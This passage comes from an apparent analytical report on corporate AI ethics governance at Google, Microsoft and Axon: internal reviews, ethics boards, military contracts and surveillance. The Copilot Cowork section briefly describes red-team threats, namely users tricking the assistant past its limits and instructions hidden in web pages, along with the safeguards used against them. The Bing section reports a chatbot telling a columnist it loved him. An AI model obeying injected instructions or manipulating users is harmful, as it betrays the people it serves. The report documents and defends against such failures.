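- The training texts are too numerous to check for racist or sexist language.
- Work on ever larger models draws effort away from other approaches.
- Fluent text can fool people into thinking that the machine understands what it writes.

Google requires its researchers to submit papers for internal review before they publish. Gebru submitted this one on 7 October and had approval a day later, according to Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits*. In late November Megan Kacholia, a research executive, told her to retract it or remove the Google researchers' names, and gave her about a week. Kacholia sent a list of objections to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, and told him to read it to Gebru but not give her a copy. By Gebru's recollection and notes, the objections included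 claims that the paper was too bleak and that Google had "engineered" its own uses of the models to avoid the problems described.

Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and created a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after preparing her team. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nothing came of them. On 2 December Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment immediately. Gebru said Google had fired her, but Google said she had resigned.

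Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed Gebru's email to the list and the one that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, then sent to staff. Dean wrote that the authors had given one day's notice when the rules required two weeks, and had submitted the paper to a conference without waiting for feedback. He said reviewers from several departments then found that it ignored newer research on making the models more efficient and less biased. In his view, Gebru had issued an ultimatum and Google had accepted her resignation.

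Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before she began writing, and that in two months they had only asked her for updates. More than 30 researchers had received the paper for comment. She objected most to being ordered to retract it without being told who had criticized it or being given a chance to change it.

Some of Dean's case is hard to reconcile with how Google treated other papers. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. A staff protest letter used data from past reviews to dispute the two-week rule. The draft had 128 references and mentioned some of the work on efficiency and bias, though it argued that this work was not enough. The conference later accepted it. Missing citations are normally a reason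 to revise a paper, and Gebru had asked how to revise hers.

The paper may not have been the only cause. Gebru had clashed with managers over the treatment of women and Black employees, and one Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm". According to Google, managers withheld the details of the feedback because they feared she would spread it around the company. Simonite could not find out who decided to stop the paper, or why the company reacted so quickly.

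Mitchell then wrote a script to search her work email for notes on alleged discrimination, according to people inside Google. The company suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, saying she had broken its conduct and security rules, including by taking confidential documents out of the company. Her lawyers said Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Both accounts could be true, since she could have broken the rules while documenting real complaints.

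Whatever the motives, within three months Google had removed both leaders of the team best placed to criticise its language models. The team had never had a formal right to review products, but removing its leaders came close to removing the reviewers. Google also tightened the procedure that had let managers stop the paper. In December 2020 The Verge Today (2020) described a further review for "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before testing Google's own services for bias. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained internally that company lawyers had altered another paper on language models, playing down the problems it reported and deleting references to Google's technology.

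Within two days, more than 1,400 employees had signed a letter supporting Gebru. Bengio and a director with 16 years at the company resigned. Dean apologised for not handling the matter more sensitively, and Google added progress on diversity to senior executives' performance reviews. It did not reinstate either researcher. It merged its responsible AI teams under the executive Marian Croak and pointed out that hundreds of people still worked on responsible AI.

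In interviews with VentureBeat in 2021, Gebru doubted that ethics teams could do their job inside companies without strong labour and whistleblower laws. Mitchell still thought it possible, because a company can weigh profit as one value among several.

### Removing the promises on weapons and surveillance

Google kept the four exclusions for more than six years. On 4 February 2025 it published new principles without the promises on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, co-wrote the post explaining the change. Intelligibberish's *Google Hands the Pentagon Its Entire AI Stack for Classified Work* (2026) quotes the post's reference to a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" in a more complex geopolitical landscape. Hassabis has also argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic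 values prevail.

According to Turner, Google's test is now whether the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. In 2018 Google applied this test only to technologies that might cause harm in general, and ruled out weapons and the worst kinds of surveillance entirely. The revision in effect extended the test to weapons and surveillance of that kind. Hassabis later told staff that the principles had not changed. Turner replied that a principle is something you commit to in advance, so that you cannot talk yourself out of it when the benefits look large.

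This is a clear case of rewriting the rule. Google made the change openly, for reasons many people in Western governments would share, and more than a year before the contract that caused the next big protest. There is therefore no sign that it changed the text to get a particular deal through. But the 2018 promise was most useful for refusing military customers under pressure, and Google dropped it before that pressure was strongest.

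### The Pentagon contract of 2026

Google's internal review continued to function after the revision. Early in 2026 the company entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, and its proposal was among those that succeeded. It withdrew on 11 February. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg and reported in *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google officially cited a lack of resources, and a spokesperson said it wanted to concentrate on projects where its models were most effective, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

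Two months later, on 27 April, Google made a much broader agreement, amending an existing contract so that the Pentagon could use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The same day, more than 600 employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that more than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents.

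Under the contract, Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, the two uses that worried staff most. But lawyers who examined the wording doubt that it binds the Pentagon to anything. Google cannot veto the government's operational decisions and must adjust its safety filters when the government asks, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that OpenAI's agreement seemed to include a guarantee, missing from Google's, against some kinds of domestic surveillance. He added that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so other clauses might weaken the guarantee.

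Google had previously accepted limits on its control over a government customer. In 2021, while the original principles were still in force, it and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the terms barred both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular parts of the government. Google has said that this work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks.

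Turner spent two months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal or improve its terms, and wrote a 25-page proposal during time off. The proposal included contract language ruling out autonomous targeting without human control, and a review body appointed by Google's chief scientist. The sales side would get two of the body's seven seats, and the body could delay a contract by up to ten days. Executives could overrule it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would list each time they did. They could dissolve it only after giving notice and disclosing any unresolved breaches it had found. Turner designed these rules to stop anyone from quietly weakening the body, as Google had done with its principles.

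Hassabis asked two senior policy employees to evaluate the proposal. Members of their staff liked it but warned that an answer would take months, and Google signed before one came. Turner allows that there may have been a legitimate reason for the delay. Hassabis distrusts such boards. He had once tried to put DeepMind under its own partly independent board, but Pichai refused, and Hassabis came to believe that such a board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch". He preferred to take part in decisions himself. Turner replies that an executive who does so faces the same pressure, with less transparency and a financial stake in the company.

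Google told the BBC that it reviews all its public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes the AI Principles, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report. If so, the classified deal passed the review that had apparently stopped the drone project. The outcomes may have differed because reviewers could see the purpose of a drone swarm contest but not of a contract for any lawful use. Google may never learn what the military does with a general-purpose model on a classified network, which leaves reviewers with little to weigh against the benefits. This resembles getting the reviewers to approve what the rule was meant to stop, though there is no evidence that managers hid anything from them.

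### Why protest worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

In 2018 staff made Google give up Maven, a contract it already held, something no committee had done. Their action also led to the rules that the committees later applied. In March 2026 officials in Washington were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had walked away from Maven, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes.

By then the staff were in a weaker position. The 2018 petition had about 4,000 signatures, by The Next Web's count, while the 2026 letter had around a thousand. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues had never heard of the deal, because Google had not told them it was negotiating one. A former employee who resigned over Maven said the company had since closed its internal social network and many internal mailing lists, which made it harder for staff to organise. Layoffs across the industry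 had also made managers less afraid of threats to quit.

Google's competitors OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so a refusal by Google would not have kept advanced AI out of classified work. Refusing could also have hurt Google, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for doing so. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to.

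Turner decided early on that Google could ignore a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few people it could hardly replace, and tried to recruit Dean, by then Google's chief scientist. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. In March 2026 he signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, but there is no public sign that he threatened to leave over Google's own deal. He left in August without publicly linking his departure to the contract. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) places his departure among wider troubles at DeepMind, where Hassabis stepped down as chief executive the same day.

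Other employees resigned and said the military work was the reason. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director did so in June. The DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch and engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October. Liguori had stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and she explained her reasons in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She told the BBC that the terms of her employment forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. The resignations did not change the Pentagon contract, but Google reversed its policy of gagging former staff, and Breese gives Liguori's campaign part of the credit.

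## Microsoft: a review office and a release board

Google's committees judged deals one at a time. Microsoft built a more elaborate system, with a company-wide rulebook, a permanent office to apply it, and fixed criteria for deciding which projects need closer review.

The system grew out of Aether, an internal committee that advised Microsoft's leaders on AI ethics. The Office of Responsible AI now writes the rules and reviews the riskiest projects. Its rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, dates from 2019. In 2022 the office released a 27-page document that, according to Semafor, detailed how Microsoft would apply its principles across its products.

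Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a further rewrite of the Standard, to which more than 80 employees from over 30 teams contributed. Some requirements cover every AI model, platform or application that Microsoft develops. Others apply only in particular situations, such as when a system acts on a user's behalf or holds open-ended conversations that might create an emotional attachment. The Standard now also covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses or offers on its websites.

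A Responsible AI Council oversees the programme and meets every quarter. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the council. Its members are corporate vice presidents from all parts of the business, including engineering and sales. The executives who supervise the reviews are therefore also responsible for building and selling the products.

### One request through the review

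The ethics staff in the interview studies often had to ask around to learn what their colleagues were building. At Microsoft, by contrast, employees submit their generative AI products and features for review. They answer a few factual questions, and an automated system uses the answers to select the requirements that apply.

Some uses need more than this. Microsoft explains its categories in an entry for the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an international scheme under which AI companies describe their safety practices. Restricted uses are subject to specific limits, and employees must report sensitive uses to the Office of Responsible AI. A use is sensitive if foreseeable use or misuse of the system could do any of the following:

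- seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, as a system that decides who gets healthcare first might
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict people's human rights, as image-recognition cameras in public places might restrict the right to assemble.

Copilot Cowork, an assistant that Microsoft released in 2026, went through a sensitive-use review. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and Cowork carries it out through the user's Microsoft 365 account, for example by sending emails or arranging meetings. Microsoft says Cowork qualified for review because it can act by itself. None of the three criteria for review mentions autonomy, so the office evidently reads them broadly.

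The Sensitive Uses team first worked out what could go wrong, with help from the AI Red Team, a group of employees who attack Microsoft's products to find their weaknesses. A user might trick Cowork into ignoring its limits. A stranger might hide instructions in a web page, and Cowork might obey them as if they came from the user. Cowork might also produce harmful content or make mistakes.

The team building Cowork then tested it for these problems and added safeguards. Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions already gave permission. It can access only data the user can access, and it does not assess an individual employee's performance, even when asked. It warns the user when it detects possible hidden instructions. Microsoft offered Cowork to customers in an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available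 in June.

In this case, specialists from outside the product team helped choose the risks, but the product team ran the custom tests. Microsoft says that separate assessment teams check the results before a release. It reports that Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the problems, but gives no figures and doesn't say what it compared Cowork with. Outsiders can follow the procedure but can't judge whether Cowork was safe enough to release.

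### How often the reviewers refuse

The Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, roughly a quarter of the more than 1,900 it has handled since 2019. More than 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% involved systems built for a particular customer. Over the same twelve months, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through the broader review.

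These figures measure how busy the reviewers are. Microsoft does not report with them how many projects the reviewers refused, or how many they sent back for major changes. The company says it has declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. But that claim means little without details like those Google's executives gave about the lending system they turned down, such as what the customer wanted and why the committee said no.

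The case studies in the transparency report have a similar limitation. They describe products that Microsoft went on to release, so they are better evidence that reviews improve products than that reviews prevent releases.

Before Microsoft released the image generator MAI-Image-1 in autumn 2025, its developers tested the model without any filters, added filters for text and images, and tried to get past them with hostile prompts. A final check on child safety showed that the model sometimes drew children when nobody had asked for them, for example in a picture of people jumping on a trampoline. The developers made the filter stricter, knowing that it would also block some harmless pictures. This made the product slightly worse, though Microsoft lost far less than it would by turning away a large customer.

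Microsoft also works with outside evaluators. Over the year it worked with ten firms that test AI systems for general weaknesses, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It has agreements with the American and British government institutes for AI testing. These evaluators may notice problems that employees miss or would rather not raise. However, Microsoft describes their role as giving feedback, which is different from deciding whether a product can go on sale.

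### The closure of the Ethics and Society team

One former employee recalled that colleagues would read the principles from the Office of Responsible AI and say, "I don't know how this applies." A separate team, Ethics and Society, had the job of helping them apply the principles to particular products. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* recounts the team's history.

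In 2020 the team had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. They had invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm their products might do. Later they worked on the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's products.

In October 2022 a reorganisation cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told them that Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing staff very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused because "the pressures remain the same". He promised that the team was evolving and not going away. But on 6 March 2023, during layoffs of 10,000 people across Microsoft, he told the remaining members on a video call that the company was closing the team.

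Microsoft replied that it was spending more on responsible AI overall, and that over six years it had increased the number of people working on it in the product teams and the Office of Responsible AI. Platformer counted three groups at the company still working on AI risks. Most of those who left the team in October had moved to other jobs at Microsoft.

Montgomery also had a reasonable argument for the reorganisation. He wanted more of the work to happen inside the product teams, where ethics staff are likely to hear about a product while it is still easy to change. But they may find it harder to object when their own manager has a launch date to meet. Interviews with ethics staff elsewhere suggest that reorganisations also break the working relationships these staff rely on.

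The timing is harder to defend. Microsoft shrank the team when it had the most work to do, as the company was about to put a powerful new technology into products used around the world. Microsoft had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year, and Montgomery attributed the cut to pressure to move fast. Scott, one of the two executives he named, now co-leads the council that oversees responsible AI.

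Even before the cuts, the team could only make suggestions, as a dispute over Bing Image Creator shows. The tool uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written descriptions. In 2022 the team warned in a memo that a prompt containing just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. It suggested blocking the names of living artists, or creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for their name. Employees said Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool in response to the memo. Both statements may be true, since Microsoft could have made other changes.

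### A test in India without approval

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and the two companies ran a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to provide a stronger review of the most capable models. They agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review, which the board was to carry out before the model's first release. In October 2023, while OpenAI was still working on its own risk framework, Microsoft described the board to the British government. It said the companies had set up the process in 2021, well before any law required one, and had used it on several models, including GPT-4.

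In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its search engine, Bing, in India that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. The board had not yet reviewed the model. Fortune (2023) found that a user in India had complained in November about rude replies from a chatbot called Sydney. OpenAI also warned Microsoft that the early model could give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. Microsoft launched the chatbot publicly in February 2023 anyway. Within days the chatbot had told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it was in love with him and that he was unhappily married.

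Microsoft said that month it had been testing chat features in India since late 2020, using "earlier models", as Semafor reported. The missing approval became public only in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently resigned from OpenAI, described it to Roose (2024). Kokotajlo, who had heard about it from others, said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to prevent a wider release.

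Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and the NZ Herald printed the article with only this denial. After publication, Shaw reversed himself, saying that "after more research" Microsoft had found that Bing did run a small test with an early version of the model. The safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

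Kokotajlo's complaint was correct, but Microsoft's denial did some damage while it lasted. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* told readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations that they would be disappointed, since Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint and Microsoft denied it.

Microsoft clearly skipped the review here, and later approval was a poor substitute because users in India had already used the chatbot. Microsoft can fairly say that the test was small. Shaw also said that a predecessor of the board had approved the first public release of GPT-4 technology, so the procedure may have been less settled in 2022 than Microsoft's description to the British government suggests.

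But people at OpenAI knew the approval was missing. The New Yorker reported in April 2026, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, that an employee had taken aside a member of OpenAI's board of directors and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefings. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the breach "was kind of completely ignored". If Shaw's first answer was an honest mistake, Microsoft's spokesman could not easily find out in 2024 whether one of the company's most important models had gone through its most important review, and a company can't enforce a rule without keeping track of violations.

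### The Israeli military's use of Azure

A review before release can't catch everything a customer later does with a product. Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, rents storage and processing power to organisations that decide for themselves how to use it. Microsoft's main protection against misuse is its terms of service, which prohibit uses such as the mass surveillance of civilians.

In 2025 employees and journalists raised concerns about the Israeli military's use of Azure in the war in Gaza. The Associated Press had found that Israel's defence ministry relied heavily on Azure to store intelligence, translate communications and support AI systems connected with airstrikes, according to SC Media's *Microsoft cuts services to Israeli military unit*. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to look for further facts. In a May statement, Microsoft (2025) said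 the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy. On 25 September Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including records of the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore switched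 off certain cloud storage and AI services.

The outside reporting exposed the use, and the internal review confirmed some of it. Smith thanked The Guardian and said its sources had information Microsoft could not get, because the company does not read its customers' files in such investigations.

But privacy explains only part of the earlier failure. The evidence that Smith cited came from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, and the first review had also looked at documents. Most likely, the reviewers did not know what to look for. A large storage bill would not seem unusual to someone who did not know what was being stored. Microsoft described the new allegations as "additional and precise". The company also had an obvious reason not to search very hard for violations by an important customer, though there is no evidence that this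 affected the first review.

The decision lost Microsoft some business and risked offending a government, but its effect on the surveillance is less certain. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, apparently moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first report, according to later Guardian reporting quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft acted seven weeks after the first report, and much of what it wanted to stop may already have moved elsewhere by then.

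Employees who had protested against the contracts claimed part of the credit. Less than a month before the decision, members of the group No Azure for Apartheid had staged a sit-in inside Smith's office. They said Microsoft was the first American technology company since the war began to stop selling some technologies to the Israeli military, but complained that the cut affected only a few services for one unit. One organiser said the "vast majority" of the contract was intact, according to a Verge article reproduced by TechYes. Smith confirmed that Microsoft would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel.

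Microsoft described its relationship with the Israeli defence ministry as a standard commercial one, under the same terms of service as any other customer's. It could therefore enforce its rule once it knew that someone was breaking it. Google's Project Nimbus contract, by contrast, reportedly barred it from denying services to particular parts of the Israeli government.

Outsiders also find technical faults. Microsoft's transparency report describes how external researchers found a way to make its Copilot assistant open files without leaving the usual trace in the audit log, which customers rely on to see who has opened what. Microsoft searched over 90 million security logs, found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, and then fixed it. The company has a department to receive such reports and treats them as a normal part of security, but it has no equally routine way to learn that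 a customer is using Azure for something its terms forbid, so it still depends largely on leaks for that.

### A draft code for the models

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models, published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The 37-page document is meant to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

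The Responsible AI Standard covers what employees should do before they release a system, whereas the new draft code covers how the system should behave. Microsoft intends to use the draft to guide how it develops its models in 2027 and beyond, so nobody can yet fairly check a model's behaviour against it.

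## Axon: an outside ethics board with no veto

Google and Microsoft relied mainly on their own employees to review products. Axon, an American company that sells equipment to police forces, asked a board of outsiders for advice. The board advised Axon for four years, until most of its members resigned in protest.

Axon makes the Taser, a weapon that fires barbed probes and disables people with an electric shock. About 94% of American police agencies issue Tasers to their officers. Axon is also the country's largest maker of police body cameras and runs an online service for storing digital evidence. One of its AI tools finds faces in recordings so that police can hide them before releasing the footage.

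### What Axon promised the board

Axon created its AI ethics board in 2018. A year later the board had 11 members, including computer scientists, lawyers and people with experience in law enforcement. Axon picked the first members, who then suggested others. Axon paid members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, though some declined the fee or gave it to charity. Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended. The Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University's law school, drafted the agendas and helped prepare the reports. Its director, the law professor Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it.

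The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) says the board's job was to give advice, "not to formally approve particular products". The members had no veto, but Axon promised to talk to them before launching any product that raised ethical concerns, and to explain how its algorithms worked, what data it had trained them on and how customers might misuse them. The members could also send written questions to Axon's engineers, and they reported in 2019 that the company had never refused them an answer.

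In return, they signed non-disclosure agreements. They had to keep a product secret while Axon was developing it, but could discuss it freely once Axon had made it public.

Some critics distrusted the arrangement from the start. In April 2018 about forty civil rights and civil liberties groups wrote to the board, asking it to permanently rule out real-time face recognition on body cameras and to give people from heavily policed communities a central role. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited declined to join, some because of the non-disclosure agreements.

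### The advice on facial recognition

The board spent more time on facial recognition than on any other technology. It considered three uses that it expected to be relatively uncontroversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten their licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a short "most wanted" list. All three raised more difficulties than it expected. Police might scan a driver's face only with consent, for example, but people often do not feel free to refuse an officer. A false match with the wanted list could lead an officer to expect danger when approaching an innocent person.

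The board members concluded that face recognition worked poorly on body cameras and made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour. They advised Axon not to develop products that match faces to a database. At the least, they wrote, nobody should use the technology on body cameras until it was far more accurate and worked equally well for all groups. They also wanted evidence of real benefits, and a public, democratic decision in each place that adopted it. Unlike the civil rights groups, they left open whether its use on body cameras could ever be justified.

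Axon accepted the advice on 27 June 2019, the day the report came out, according to AFP's *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019). Smith's commitment was narrower than the recommendation. He said Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", as quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*, which left the company free to continue research and to reverse the decision later.

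Axon gave up little by making this decision. Smith had already said on a 2018 earnings call that the technology was not accurate enough for body cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*, and no Axon employees were building face matching into a product. But the board did get Axon to take a public position, with published reasons that anyone could later cite against the company.

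The members also credited themselves with other changes: Axon withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, promoted legislation on licence-plate readers and set up a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. At other times, it rejected their advice.

### A year of work on the Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to build ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. A Taser reaches at most 25 feet, so an officer facing an armed person often uses a gun. A flying Taser might save that person's life without endangering the officer.

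Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues (2023) report in *Axon's Project ION* that the board considered only this use, which it found the most persuasive, and designed a small trial with strict safeguards. A human would make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing was within the rules. Local legislators would have to authorise the drones, the public would get video of each incident, and Axon could disable the product if a police force misused it.

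Axon also paid for a review of research on whether ordinary Tasers reduce violence. Only three studies provided evidence about cause and effect, and their results were mixed. In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, without a matching fall in gun use, though incidents decreased after Axon changed its training materials.

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the trial, even with every safeguard in place. The four supporters pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and thought the safeguards made it reasonable to try the drones in a few cities. The majority doubted that police would keep to the safeguards. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, and officers fired by one often find work at another. A successful trial in a well-run agency would lead to sales to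 worse ones.

The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway. They had begun writing a public report, due that autumn, and had not yet explained their reasons to the company.

### Five days in June 2022

On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon (2022) announced that it had "formally begun development" of Taser drones for schools. A gunman had killed 21 children and teachers in Uvalde, Texas, the week before. Under Axon's plan, a remote operator guided by the school's cameras would fly a drone to an attacker and disable him within 60 seconds. Fortune (2022) reported that the drone could ram the attacker if the Taser failed. Axon planned a working prototype for 2023 and a full product for 2024. It disclosed that most of the board had advised against drones for police, and said it had asked the board to reconsider the matter because of the recent shootings.

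Axon had told the board members of its plan shortly before the announcement. Friedman later told The Markup that he had "begged Rick not to go public with the weaponized drone plan" without consulting the board (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). The board had discussed school shootings only briefly and had designed no safeguards for drones in schools. It had also warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance, which the new plan required. Many members also thought the plan was impractical, because attackers often wear body armour that can stop a Taser and drones cannot open doors. Axon later suggested cutting openings in all the doors to let the drones through.

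On Sunday 5 June, board member Wael Abd-Almageed, a computer engineer, told Reuters that he and eight colleagues on the 12-member board were resigning. Smith announced a pause the same day, according to Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). On Monday the nine published their reasons in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They wrote that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them, in a way that struck many of them as "trading on the tragedy" of the recent shootings in Uvalde and Buffalo, and that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner".

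Smith had already rejected the charge of exploiting the shootings. He told the Associated Press that the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022). He called it unfortunate that the members had left before Axon "had a chance to address their technical questions". In a statement quoted in Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), he admitted he had moved quickly but described the drone as "an idea, not a product".

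That description does not fit easily with the announcement, which gave delivery dates and invited business partners to get in touch. Smith has a better case on openness, since Axon announced the drone before building it and reported the board's vote even though doing so was against its own interest. But he could have given the board a few weeks before going public. Balsamo reported in *Company halts plans for Taser drone* that Friedman saw the public dialogue Smith wanted as "really just jumping over the head of the board".

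Axon was entitled to reject the board's eight-to-four vote, because the board was purely advisory. But it broke its promise to let the board discuss the pros and cons of a risky new application while the company was still considering it. The year of work on police drones was no substitute for that review, because drones in school ceilings would operate among children and need cameras throughout the building.

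### What the resignations achieved

Axon went ahead despite the board's vote, but paused hours after the news that nine members were leaving. The resignations were probably not the only cause. The digital rights group EFF (2022), whose surveillance litigation director was one of the nine, also thanked the many people who had objected on social media. Smith attributed the pause simply to "feedback".

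Still, the resignations carried more weight than criticism from people with no ties to Axon would have. The members knew the proposal in detail, and they had worked with the company for years, praised it in public and defended their decision to join. Google's 2019 council, by contrast, collapsed before its first meeting. In January 2023 the former Axon members published the arguments on both sides of their vote and the full list of safeguards, which legislators and other companies can use.

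The board members could raise public alarm about the drone only because Axon had announced it. If Axon had continued in secret after the vote, their non-disclosure agreements would have let them resign but not reveal what the company was building.

Resigning also works only once. The board disbanded soon afterwards, and its members could no longer see products that Axon had not yet released. The pause did not end Axon's interest in armed drones either. By the time the former members published their report, Smith was talking to teachers and policymakers to build support for them. By September 2023, Axon had bought a military drone maker, The Markup reported.

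### A new council and a test in Edmonton

Axon's *Innovating Responsibly* says the company seeks feedback from its new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council when it uses AI. On 2 December 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a test of facial recognition on body cameras, the oldest issue the earlier board had dealt with. Smith wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025) that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" the council. He did not say what its members had advised or whether any of them had objected. In 2019, by contrast, anyone could compare the board's recommendation with the company's decision.

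The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes a test that began on 3 December. Up to 50 officers wore cameras that compared the faces they recorded with police mugshots. The officers received no alerts. Trained colleagues checked possible matches later, and the police promised that after the test they would delete the still images used for matching.

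The watch list was much longer than the "most wanted" list the old board had imagined. According to an Associated Press article in Sentinel Colorado, it contained 724 people with warrants for serious crimes and another 6,341 whom police had flagged for reasons such as violence, weapons or risk of escape.

Smith argued that the technology had become significantly more accurate since 2019. He promised to set the system to avoid false matches, even if that meant missing some people on the list. But Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can affect accuracy more for darker-skinned people in all such systems. Axon was therefore testing a technology that, by its own account, might still not meet the board's condition of working equally well for everyone.

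A silent test is a sensible way to find out how large the problem is, because a false match cannot send an officer after the wrong person during a shift. Friedman called a pilot "a great idea" in principle, but he objected that Axon had not published its evaluations. He also said police and a supplier should not make such a decision without local legislators and rigorous scientific testing.

Smith now describes the 2019 decision as a pause, which fits the words "at this time". The board had intended to decide when to reopen the question, but by 2025 it no longer existed, so Axon could judge whether the conditions had been met. The decision had also been easy when Smith himself thought the technology too poor to sell. Once he thought it had improved, and police were asking for it, keeping the promise would have meant giving up a possible product. Axon could not simply blame competition, because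 its closest rival, Motorola Solutions, said it could offer the same feature for spotting people but had chosen not to.

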